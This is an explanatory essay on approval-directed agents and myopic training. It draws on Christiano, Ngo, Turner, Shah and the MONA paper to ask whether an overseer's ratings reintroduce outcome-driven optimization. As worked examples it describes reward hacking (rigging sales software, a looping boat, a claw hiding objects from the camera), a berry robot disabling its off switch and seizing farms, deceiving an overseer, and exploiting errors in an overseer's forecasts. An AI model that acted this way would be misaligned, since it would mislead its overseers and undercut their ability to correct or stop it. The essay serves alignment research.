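# Whether an overseer's approval of long-range plans brings back outcome-driven optimization

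## Agents that do what an overseer would approve

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that estimates, before each step, how highly an overseer would rate each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer may be a person, a group or another AI system. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. An ordinary chess program looks for moves that lead to checkmate, while an approval-directed one makes the moves its overseer would pick after thinking hard about the position.

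Agents that do what an overseer would approve are appealing largely because they have no goal out in the world that someone could get disastrously wrong. But people judge plans mostly by where they expect them to lead. If an overseer rates plans by how good their effects seem likely to be in thirty years, an agent that follows those ratings may end up steering toward distant outcomes. Researchers disagree about how far this undermines the safety case for approval, and their arguments draw heavily on reinforcement learning.

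### Reward and the Q-function

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a situation s takes an action a and receives a number called the reward. The situation then changes and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Because an action can also affect later rewards, the target is usually the *return*, which is the present reward plus all later ones, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay.

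G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives the example of a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 "completely myopic", because only the immediate reward counts.

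The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected total of present and future reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting well. Suppose a farmer can sell the timber on a field for 3 units now and earn nothing afterward, or spend 10 units planting an orchard that brings in 4 units in each of the next five years. With a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.9, the orchard's Q-value is −10 + 4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵), or about 4.7, against 3 for the timber. A farmer who looks only at this year's money sells the timber, but one who knows the Q-values can choose the orchard without further planning, because its Q-value already includes the five harvests. An overseer who rates a plan by its long-run prospects gives the agent much the same kind of number.

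### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's proposal appears in *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory essays. In it, an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. M(s,a) stands for Hugh's rating of action a in situation s. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected M(s,a), without summing over later steps.

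Hugh, the overseer, rarely has to rate anything. Arthur, the agent, only has to predict what Hugh would say, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a moment. The imagined Hugh can also have computers and assistants, and he can rate very small steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which line to examine next, and the final move would follow from such choices. Christiano hoped that Hugh's abilities could grow along with Arthur's, with each generation of agents helping to oversee the next.

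The 2026 essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* takes up a contrast drawn by the researcher Abram Demski. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is a family of training schemes that Christiano developed later.) An agent that tries to maximize the evaluation a human eventually gives can succeed by deceiving or brainwashing the human. An approval-directed agent relies on how the human, as they are now, would judge each plan, and people in their right minds rate a plan to brainwash them very low.

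Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the lesser of their abilities. Arthur won't make a strong move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder. Christiano accepted this limitation and also saw it as a protection. Arbital's *Act based agents* says that agents of this family "only have as much foresight as the user", which is part of why Christiano expected them to be robust. If Arthur turns out cleverer than anyone expected, the extra ability goes unused, and the designers can fix that by trial and error.

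Christiano's Arbital essay makes two further claims for the design. The first is that it fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and barely looks at proposals before rating them, Arthur behaves lackadaisically, people notice, and somebody corrects the ratings. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because correction would interfere with that goal, which gives the agent a reason to hide the mistake. The second claim is that the design fixes few choices in advance. The designer of a goal-directed agent may have to decide at the start which theory of rational choice it follows, what it believes before seeing any evidence, and how it treats infinite quantities, and the agent may never revise a bad choice. Arthur can change any of these, or even change overseers, whenever Hugh would approve of the change.

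A sequel, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, adds an argument about how much the overseer needs to know. A person judging how good an entire future would be might have to think through billions of years of history in societies utterly unlike our own, but rating an action well enough to guide an agent requires knowing only what the agent knows. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given Arthur's evidence. If he does this at least as carefully as Arthur can, predicting Hugh's verdict is as useful to Arthur as predicting the diamond's location.

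These are arguments from plausibility, and the claim of robustness was challenged early. Christiano argued that even a crude model of human beings is enough to predict that they would not approve of an agent killing them, so a range of slightly wrong models would still lead to safe behaviour. In the comments under the essay on Arbital, Ryan Carey replied that this holds for actions people normally take, but that an agent searching for the single highest-rated action may well find a strange one that the model of Hugh overrates. Carey's point seems right, but how much it weakens Christiano's argument depends on how hard the agent searches and how good the ratings are, and therefore on what Hugh is rating.

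### How distant aims get into the ratings

Christiano instructs Hugh to rate action a above action b if he expects a to have better consequences. The Arbital essay refines this instruction with an example in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur's expected rating is 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying put. Arthur therefore drives, and runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster for what may be a trivial gain.

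One fix is for Hugh to give lower ratings to risky behaviour as such. The other is for him to give ratings "that reflect the utilities of possible outcomes", as Christiano put it, with a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small deduction for needless caution. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting. The expected rating for driving is still 0.99, which is now below the rating for waiting, so Arthur waits. Christiano recommended both fixes. The second makes Arthur safer by turning Hugh's ratings into a measure of how good the results will be.

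Suppose a coastal town has an AI adviser on flooding, and a panel of engineers rates the adviser's proposals on the day it makes them. The engineers rate a proposal to raise the sea wall 0.6, because they expect the wall to work well for fifteen years and then need replacing at ruinous cost. They rate a proposal to buy out the lowest streets and let them revert to salt marsh 0.8. The buyout would be expensive and unpopular for a decade, but they expect it to leave the town drier and richer in thirty years. The adviser predicts these ratings and recommends the buyout.

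This adviser consults a prediction about what some engineers would say this afternoon, and nobody gave it a goal for the middle of the century. But its recommendation depends on conditions thirty years away, and would have been different if the engineers had made a different long-range forecast. Christiano acknowledged this in the Arbital sequel, where he wrote that the approval function "encodes reasoning about the consequences" of each possible action. In Arbital's essay on act-based agents, he conceded that it was "not entirely clear what the key difference is" between agents like Arthur and ordinary rational agents. A chess player can have preferences about castling now, keeping a bishop, winning the game, the respect that winning brings, and a fulfilling life. These preferences run from narrow to broad, and Christiano could not say where along that range a preference becomes dangerous.

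### Three meanings of "outcome-driven"

Calling the town's adviser outcome-driven could mean that its training rewards it for what actually happens, that its goal is a certain outcome, or that its behaviour steers the town toward one. Each can be true without the others.

In training, it matters when the overseer gives the rating. *Foresight approval* is given from a forecast, before anyone knows the action's results. The engineers give foresight approval, so if the marsh fails in year 25, none of the scores that trained the adviser change. *Hindsight approval* is given after the overseer has observed some or all of the results. These terms are close to those used by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *RLHS*, a study of AI systems that advise shoppers, diners and students. A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution can rate the assistant as soon as the conversation ends, while still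 believing whatever it said, or after learning whether the chosen set has 8K. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes for the later rating. Christiano had listed "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that an imagined Hugh might draw on, so the original proposal does not exclude it.

His more practical version, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, does keep the scored action's results out of the score. The system carries out about 99 per cent of its proposed actions at once. A second learner inspects the rest and may challenge a proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge. The system then asks for a new action instead of carrying out the scored one, so every score the first learner receives is based only on a description of the action.

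Training methods also differ in how many earlier actions a reward reinforces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at step ten also reinforces the nine steps before it. In *myopic training*, each action is reinforced only by the feedback for that step, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Myopic training can use either kind of approval. If the engineers waited thirty years and then scored the single recommendation they had received, the training would still be myopic, though the score would depend on real floods. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, combines myopic training with foresight approval and rules out ratings that depend on directly observing an action's consequences.

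*Myopic cognition* means choosing actions without caring about their long-term results, however the agent was trained. A myopic agent can still think about the long term. The adviser may have to model tides and land prices decades ahead to predict what the engineers will say, but it would count as myopic if it cared only about the rating.

The difference would show if the adviser discovered that the ground under the proposed marsh was sinking. An adviser that cares only about the rating would report this because the engineers would surely approve. An adviser that cares about keeping the town dry also has a reason to report it, but if it doubts that the plain facts will persuade the engineers, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger too, even though they would condemn that.

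Training does not determine which of these advisers a developer gets. In comments on Arbital, Christiano described a worry held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. A system that learns to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get "utility" slightly wrong, and act on its mistaken version with fatal results. Christiano was unconvinced, because such a prediction looks absurd to a human and he thought a capable predictor would at least notice that it was uncertain. His reply assumes that the system is still trying to predict the human. If training has instead produced a system that cares about the utility it inferred, accurately predicting human disapproval would not be enough to stop it. This is one reason Christiano also wanted approval to govern an agent's internal decisions.

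The adviser can be judged by where its recommendations take the town, regardless of its inner workings. Full *outcome-driven optimization* means selecting actions by their results, including results nobody foresaw. A system that tried thousands of flood defences and kept whatever worked would do this, and might choose a defence that no engineer could explain. Foresight approval alone cannot make the adviser do the same, because an effect that the engineers would never predict adds nothing to a plan's rating. But the adviser does steer towards results they can predict, and better engineers would extend that range. If their forecasts were perfect, ranking plans by approval could be equivalent to ranking them by results, and in 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo argued for an exact equivalence between the two.

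## Why accurate approval of plans favours the same actions as pursuing the outcome

Ngo's argument begins with an overseer who makes no mistakes. Suppose some reward R captures what the designers want over the whole future, and the overseer knows the optimal Q-function of R and uses its values as approval ratings. An agent that takes the highest-rated action at each step then acts optimally for R over the long run, although it never adds up rewards over time.

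The reason lies in the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal Q-function:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over every action a′ available there. When chance affects what follows, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible next situations. The second term is calculated as if the agent will act well from s′ onward, so the agent can choose the action with the highest Q-value without further planning, as with the farmer's orchard.

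### A prototype to sell or launch

A small company has a working prototype (state A). It can sell the design for a reward of 5, which ends the episode, or prepare to manufacture the product, which earns 0 and leads to state B. In state B, it can launch the product for a reward of 10 or wait and earn 0, and either choice ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Nothing follows state B, so the Q-values there are just the rewards, 10 for launching and 0 for waiting. In state A, selling has a Q-value of 5. Preparing earns 0 now but allows a launch worth 10 one step later, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If an overseer uses these Q-values as approvals, the agent prepares in state A, because 9 is higher than 5, and launches in state B, because 10 is higher than 0. A planner who knew only the rewards and thought both steps through would choose the same actions.

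Farquhar and colleagues prove the general result for MONA, their method of training on one step at a time. Their ideal approval is the value of the next situation under the best possible policy. An agent that maximizes the immediate reward plus this approval at each step is optimal for the original reward over the whole task.

They also prove a weaker result for an overseer who assumes that a fallible expert will take over after the present action. The agent then does at least as well as that expert from every situation. Suppose the expert always sells in state A and tosses a coin in state B. State B is then worth 5 on average, preparing gets an approval of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent sells. It matches the expert in A and beats the expert in B, where it would always launch. If the overseer revised the forecast to reflect this, state B would be worth 10 and preparing would get an approval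 of 9. A forecast is therefore accurate in the sense Ngo's argument requires only if it accounts for how well the agent itself will act later.

### From approval back to reward

So far the overseer has started from a reward. Ngo's more surprising claim is that this is unnecessary. Take any approval function M at all, put it where Q stands in the Bellman equation, and solve for R:

M(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ max M(s′,a′)

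R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

This reward is the approval of the current action minus the discounted approval of the best next action. If the current action ends the task, the reward is simply the approval of that action.

M now satisfies the Bellman equation for R, but the argument also depends on M being the only function that does. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical study of how sharply trained behaviour can change with small changes in reward, sets out the standard result that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Suppose two functions both solved it for the same reward, and let D be the largest gap between them. The reward terms cancel, so any gap must come from the discounted terms and can be no larger than γD. With γ = 0.9, D would be at most 0.9D, so D must be zero.

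In the company's case the formula recovers the rewards it started with:

| Situation and action | Approval | Best approval next | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sell | 5 | none | 5 |
| A, prepare | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| B, launch | 10 | none | 10 |
| B, wait | 0 | none | 0 |

Now suppose the overseer thinks the preparations would exhaust the staff, and rates preparing 4 instead of 9. The recovered reward for preparing becomes 4 − 9 = −5, so the formula turns the overseer's reluctance into a negative reward even though the overseer never thought about rewards. An agent that follows the approvals sells, because selling is rated 5 and preparing only 4. An agent that maximizes the recovered rewards over both steps also sells, because preparing and then launching totals −5 + 9 = 4, which is less than the 5 from selling.

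The recovered reward is also nearly unique. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes a proof that a Q-function determines the reward except for how it is divided among the possible next states. If preparing led to state B half the time and to a dead end otherwise, a reward of 2 for reaching B and 0 for the dead end would give the same Q-function as a reward of 1 for each. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for learning from demonstrations, uses a similar inversion. It relies on a one-to-one match between rewards and a variant of the Q-function, so it can learn that variant directly.

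Ngo conceded that the calculation can be awkward, because finding the maximum requires checking every action available next. This is easy for a company with two options but hard for a car that can turn its wheel to any angle. He still expected that anyone who could produce good approvals could find a nearly equivalent reward. The equivalence also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training.

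### Counting the future only once

The equivalence fails if the agent adds up approvals as though they were rewards. Suppose a buyer offers 12 for the prototype. Selling is now the best choice, since preparing is still worth only 9. But an agent that adds up approvals over both steps gets 12 for selling and 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for preparing and then launching. It counts the launch twice, once in the approval of preparing and once in the approval of launching.

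*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a little of this double counting can be disastrous. In the paper's example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it gets a chance to leave, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to a goal with a large reward, and it then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent typically spends 100 steps in the common state. A full round then takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or just under 1 per step.

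Suppose a designer gives the agent a reward of 5 per step in the intermediate state, because people value being close to the goal. By this measure, staying there yields 5 per step, while a full round yields only about 1. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets a true reward of -1 per step, the worst possible result. An agent that compared the true long-run values one step at a time would move on to the goal.

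*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses a kind of score that avoids the problem. The score, called the optimal advantage, is an action's Q-value minus the best Q-value available in the same situation, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. With the buyer's offer of 12, selling scores 0, preparing −3, launching 0 and waiting −10. An agent that adds these up gets 0 for selling and −3 for preparing and then launching, so it sells. Knox and colleagues prove that exact advantages lead to the same best policies whether an agent adds them up or considers only the advantage of its next action.

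An earlier study by Knox and colleagues also suggests that people's ratings already contain long-run forecasts. It tested whether people choose between short clips of behaviour by adding up the reward within each clip or by judging how far each clip departs from the best possible play. The second explanation fitted a set of human choices better. They illustrate the difference with two clips that each give a reward of −1 per step for two steps. One clip follows the best route, while the other leaves the agent 4 units worse off than it needed to be. The rewards within the clips are equal, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

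Developers of early chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow trained a scoring model on human preferences and then, in effect, set the discount factor γ to 0 when they used its scores. Knox and colleagues argue that this choice makes sense if the scores are advantages, which already account for the rest of the conversation. If the scores are advantages, an arrangement much like the one in Ngo's argument was widely used by 2022, whether or not the developers thought of it that way.

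### Berries and power

Ngo illustrated the consequence for safety with an agent that designers reward for each berry it collects. Many plans for a large harvest will include getting more equipment and land, staying in operation, and keeping others from interfering. Alignment researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals* because they help with almost any final aim. An agent may pursue them without valuing them for themselves.

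Suppose a robot can pick 10 kilos of berries a day in a season of 100 days, for a total of 1,000 kilos. If it spends the first five days building a second robot, the pair can pick 20 kilos a day for the remaining 95 days, or 1,900 kilos. A reward based on kilos picked favours building. So does an overseer who rates each action by the expected harvest, since building gets 1,900 and picking gets 1,000. If the owner plans to switch off a lone robot after day 50, disabling the off switch adds 500 kilos to the harvest. The reward favours that too, and an overseer who counts only berries and forecasts accurately will approve of it.

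Ngo thought overseers would have to rate actions in roughly this way to train agents that could compete with other systems. If an agent proposes a strategy that nobody has tried, overseers have no settled opinion of its individual steps, so they have to predict where each step leads and judge the result. More power usually makes good results easier to reach, so overseers who predict accurately will tend to favour actions that gain power.

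Ngo also thought the predictions would take a lot of work. The programmers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo guessed that if they had first needed to understand the advantages of each of its moves, the program would have arrived years or decades later. The extra work gives developers a reason to look for shortcuts, but an overseer who does the work and forecasts accurately will still approve actions that serve the instrumental goals.

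### Random scores

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher known for theorems about when optimal agents seek power, objected that the equivalence doesn't show that an agent maximizing approval would seek power. A computer could give every action in every situation a random score between 0 and 1, and an agent could always take the highest-scoring action. These scores are a valid approval function M, so the formula turns them into a reward that the agent maximizes over the long run. If maximizing such a reward were enough to make an agent seek power, this agent would seek power, but it doesn't.

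Suppose the company's random scores are 0.31 for selling, 0.74 for preparing, 0.22 for launching and 0.65 for waiting. The agent prepares to manufacture the product and then waits instead of launching it. The recovered reward for preparing is 0.74 − 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.16, and the other three rewards equal their scores. The agent's actions perfectly maximize this reward over the long run, even though nobody would describe the reward as a goal.

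Under this formula, random approvals do not make power attractive. An agent that looks far ahead usually benefits from having many options, because one of them is likely to be very good. If a situation offers two actions with random scores, the best score averages about 0.67. With 99 actions, it averages 0.99. But the formula subtracts the discounted best score from the reward for reaching the situation, so having more actions there leads to a larger deduction, which exactly cancels the benefit of the extra options.

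When chess programmers made an engine score positions at random, versions that searched further ahead still beat versions that searched less. The deeper search favoured positions with many legal moves, which are useful in chess whatever the player is trying to do.

Turner's theorems rely on a related distinction between goals about what happens and goals about what the agent does. For example, suppose an agent watches a screen and has two buttons. It can quit at the start, after which its next three presses have no effect on the screen, or it can stay, in which case the picture after each press depends on which button it pressed. Quitting leads to one possible sequence of pictures and staying leads to eight. If we assign a random value to each sequence of pictures, the agent has to stay to get the best one in eight cases out of nine. If we instead assign random values to sequences of button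 presses, the best one is equally likely to follow quitting or staying, because each allows eight. An overseer approves actions, so the reward recovered from that approval can be a goal about what the agent does.

Suppose the company can prepare either honestly or by bribing a safety inspector, and both lead to state B. An overseer rates honest preparation 9 and bribery 1, so the recovered rewards are 0 and −8. A reward that depended only on reaching B would be the same for both. If the bribe left traces, the two actions would lead to different situations, and a reward based on outcomes could then differ between them. Turner acknowledged that a goal about actions becomes a goal about observations if each observation records the previous action. But a reward that depends on such a record to penalize bribery is very different from one that counts berries or sales.

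Turner's objection shows that power-seeking can't be derived from the formula alone. It doesn't refute the berry example, which adds a fact about how the overseer arrives at the scores. Turner said that arguments about approval should use such facts, but he doubted that they would usually lead to trouble. He compared an agent that maximizes a reward for his having a fun day with one that takes actions he expects to lead to a fun adventure. The first might take over the world to secure its reward, but the second would do so only if Turner approved of many separate steps that together amounted to a takeover.

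Ngo answered that the overseer applies the same test to each judgment, so the judgments are not really separate. If the test is how many berries an action will eventually yield, an accurate overseer approves of buying land because it makes a larger harvest possible, and then approves of the larger harvest. That answer seems right for an overseer who counts only berries. It is less convincing for Turner's example of a fun day, because a person imagining a day out has many other preferences that would affect every rating.

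### Disapproving of the takeover

Rohin Shah, later the senior author on MONA, accepted that perfect approvals can be converted into perfect rewards, at least when the agent has few actions to choose from, but he asked why anyone would want to do that. The hardest part of learning from rewards is often *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later success. The overseer has already done this when they give preparing a 9. If we convert the approvals into rewards, preparing gets a reward of 0, and the agent has to discover the launch for itself and then work out that preparing made it possible. With twenty preparatory steps, it has to trace the credit back through all of them.

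Learning from approvals could also be simpler. An agent can fit a fixed set of ratings much as an image classifier fits labels. In Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, the target value for preparing keeps changing as the agent revises its estimate of what a launch is worth. Ngo agreed that merely converting approvals into rewards would make training less efficient. He thought rewards would have an advantage only if the overseer also used later evidence to correct earlier ratings. But Shah's point concerns how quickly an agent learns, and a fully trained agent would end up with the same best policy either way.

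Another of Shah's objections does concern behaviour. If an overseer sees a berry-picking agent begin to take over the world to collect more berries, the overseer will disapprove, so the agent will not take that step. Ngo replied that a reward can penalize the same step. If the people who give rewards are as good at noticing a takeover as the people who give approval, neither method has an advantage.

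Ngo's reply is correct about what a reward can express, and the −8 for bribery is an example. But setting the right penalty requires more knowledge than rating the action. Suppose that seizing every farm in the valley would raise the season's harvest from 1,000 kilos to a million. An overseer who gives approvals can stop the agent by rating the seizure anywhere below ordinary picking, without knowing how many berries the valley holds. A designer who rewards the agent per kilo must set a penalty larger than the reward for 999,000 kilos. If they guess that the reward for 100,000 is enough, the agent will still seize the farms. The formula would give the right penalty only to someone who already knew how they would rate the agent's actions after the seizure.

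This fits Shah's broader view that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. He cited a boat-racing agent that went around in circles to collect points. A person rating its individual actions would not have approved of the circling. Shah granted that a person assigning the rewards by hand might have stopped it too, and that much of the trouble came from automatic scoring. He thought the main argument for approval came from a separate question, which is how much harm follows when approvals or rewards are slightly wrong.

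Shah and Ngo agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Ngo thought that people naturally judge outcomes, and that overseers would have to do so if they wanted agents to find new strategies. Shah thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by predicting and comparing the results. He also hoped that overseers could be more capable than the agents they rate, perhaps with AI assistance, which would make them less dependent on crude measures of success.

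Ngo's formula covers both kinds of overseer, so we can't use it to determine which kind people would be. If an overseer never approves of deception, whatever the results, the formula produces a reward with a heavy penalty for deception. The agent then passes up good results that it could reach only by deceiving someone, and in that respect its behaviour is not outcome-driven.

If an overseer rates plans purely by their expected long-run results and forecasts those results accurately, the actions that score highest are the same as if a designer rewarded the results directly. If the overseer cares only about berries, those actions include seizing the valley. If the overseer also cares whether the farmers keep their land, the agent leaves the valley alone, but so would an agent with a direct reward that gave the farmers the same weight. When forecasts are accurate, rating actions in advance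 makes the agent's highest-scoring behaviour less outcome-driven only to the extent that the overseer also judges the actions themselves.

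## What happens when the overseer's forecast is wrong or manipulated

A perfect overseer would foresee every trick an agent might find. Real overseers miss some, so an agent trained on their ratings behaves differently from one trained on results. Which agent behaves better depends on what the overseer missed and how far the mistake spreads into other ratings.

### A false sales figure

Suppose the company with the prototype rewards its agent with whatever figure its sales software shows. Selling the design still earns 5 and launching the product still earns 10, but in state A the agent now has a third option: rigging the software. Rigging earns 0 at first and leads to state C, where the agent can collect a false reading of 100. With γ = 0.9, an agent trained on these rewards values rigging at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and preparing at 9, so it rigs the software once it has discovered how.

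Now suppose an overseer rates each action in advance. Rigging looks to this overseer like a small change to some reporting code, neither useful nor harmful, so they rate it 1. They rate preparing 9, and an agent trained on these ratings prepares. The agent leaves the code alone because the ratings give it no reason to change it, even though the overseer never recognized that rigging was fraud.

If the agent somehow reached state C anyway, the same overseer would see a sales figure of 100 and would rate collecting it 100. Ngo's formula for turning approvals into rewards then gives:

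| Situation and action | Value to an agent trained on the readings | Overseer's approval | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sell | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A, prepare | 9 | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| A, rig | 90 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89 |
| B, launch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C, collect | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An equivalent reward exists here too, and it includes a penalty of 89 for rigging. A designer who had missed the trick would not have included that penalty, and one who knew about it could still have set it too low, as with the farms in the valley. Ngo, replying to Shah, assumed that people notice a problem equally well under either method. Here nobody notices the problem, but the agent trained on approval still does the right thing.

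Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training have different effects when an agent can tamper with its own feedback. If an agent can raise its reward at some later step, it learns under ordinary training to seek out that step, whereas under myopic training it learns only that tampering is rewarded in situations where it is possible. But Ngo doubted that this would matter much. Basic precautions make it hard to alter the code that trains an agent, so an agent is unlikely to find a way to do it by random trial. An agent that managed it would probably have intended to, and the real problem would be where that intention came from.

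That reasoning applies better to a well-guarded training program than to a sales figure. Many agents handle the files and instruments that their scores depend on, so they can come across an exploit during ordinary work. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, the agent writes the tests that later grade its code.

The overseer's ignorance protects the company only while the rating for rigging stays below 9. The overseer might like the change for an irrelevant reason, such as tidier code, and rate it 12. The agent would then rig the software without having aimed at the false figure. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA offers no guarantee against such accidents, but they consider them much less dangerous than training that searches for reward hacks, because a long plan whose results only look good is hard to find by luck.

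The overseer would make a worse mistake if it correctly forecast the software's figure but took that figure for real sales. If it expected rigging to make the software show 100, it would rate rigging 90. The agent would then behave exactly like an agent trained on the readings.

### The boat and the claw

Shah's main defence of myopic training is that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring option, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards give an agent reasons to gain power, even if the designers never thought about power, but approval almost never does unless the overseer thinks gaining power is right.

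The boat race he cited comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish a race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

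The designers' error became serious because the agent could keep collecting the misplaced points indefinitely. The error had looked harmless because human players who score high usually also race well. OpenAI thought that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have prevented the circling, which supports Shah's reading of the case.

Some errors are harder for a human judge to spot than a boat circling a lagoon instead of racing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples of AI systems exploiting weaknesses in their objectives, describes a person judging in real time how well a model handled objects with a mechanical claw. The model learned to place the claw directly between the camera and the object. The person was paying attention but rewarded this, presumably because it looked like a grasp from that angle. The case doesn't contradict Shah's claim, since the result was a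 useless claw and not a catastrophe, but it does contradict the weaker claim that a watching human will notice such errors.

Ngo granted that myopic training might help by forcing people to keep watching the agent, but he doubted that anyone would adopt it for that reason, given how much work forecasting takes.

He also objected that Shah was comparing a reward for completing a task with approval that doesn't lead the agent to complete it. Approval that does can also favour gaining power, as in the berry example. The fact that most kinds of approval are harmless is not very reassuring if the harmless kinds can't produce a capable agent.

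### Errors that are small everywhere

A theorem that Singh and Yee proved in 1994 makes part of Shah's claim precise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the proof. Suppose an agent knows its immediate rewards and relies on an overseer's estimate of how good each next situation is, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. At any one step, the overseer may overrate the result of a poor action by ε and underrate the result of the best action by ε. After discounting, the mistaken choice costs the agent at most 2γε. The agent could make a mistake like this at every step, so over an endless task it loses at most

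2γε + γ(2γε) + γ²(2γε) + … = 2γε / (1 − γ)

The limit is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.9, an overseer whose estimates are never off by more than 0.5 could leave the company worse off by up to 0.9 on any one decision and up to 9 over an endless series of them. The survey describes the limit as pessimistic but finite.

This is reassuring about approval, but it doesn't favour approval over rewards when errors are small everywhere. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, then the total for any plan is wrong by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). An agent that picks the plan with the highest apparent total may overrate that plan and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is almost the same as the limit for approval.

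The false sales figure is a different kind of error, one that is very large but occurs in only one situation. Shah's contrast must depend on what happens to such an error during training.

### Errors that spread

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the false reading of 100 in state C also raises the value of each step that leads there. Rigging becomes worth 90 in state A. If the agent first needed a password for the software, getting it would be worth 81, and befriending the person who knows it would be worth about 73. An overseer who rates every action on its own merits may be just as wrong about state C, but that mistake gives the agent no reason to go there.

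The protection disappears if the overseer calculates each rating from other ratings. Suppose the overseer can't decide how to rate rigging the software, so they look up the highest rating they would give in state C, find 100, and discount it to 90. This is the same calculation that reinforcement learning uses. An agent trained on one rating at a time will then rig the software, even though its training is fully myopic.

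Demski saw no significant difference between ordinary Q-learning and myopic training that imitates a Q-learner. He therefore proposed turning Shah's claim into a test. Under his test, a useful concept of myopic training should cover only methods in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the results. Whether a method passes depends partly on how the errors enter the feedback.

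Demski's example was an idealized overseer made up of a person who divides a hard question among assistants, who divide their parts among their own assistants. Independent random errors in the answers do limited harm. But if one assistant reaches a wrong conclusion about what people value, and many answers further up depend on it, the result can be as bad as under ordinary reinforcement learning. Demski said he didn't know how to turn this into a definition of myopic training.

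His distinction also helps with Turner's argument that many nearly independent approvals would have to line up before an agent did anything dangerous. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and the overseer has a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get through is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if the overseer would approve all ten because of a single false belief, such as the belief that the agent is installing a security upgrade the owner ordered, the chance is 1 in 5. Ngo similarly thought that the number of situations in which the ratings are wrong is a poor measure of how small an error is, because one slight flaw in how the overseer judges can distort any number of ratings.

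Independence also gives less protection if the agent searches for mistakes. If it can choose among 20 versions of each step, and the overseer's mistakes about them are independent, the chance that the overseer wrongly approves at least one version is about 99 per cent. The chance that this happens for all ten steps is about 89 per cent. But myopic training gives the agent no reason to look for ten mistakes that serve the same plan. It rewards the agent for finding the highest-rated version of the present step, and the most overrated version will usually be a waste of time, like the claw in front of the camera.

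*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes Google DeepMind's plans for safety research, similarly argues that a highly powerful agent can still exploit approval, but that myopic training greatly reduces its opportunities to do so.

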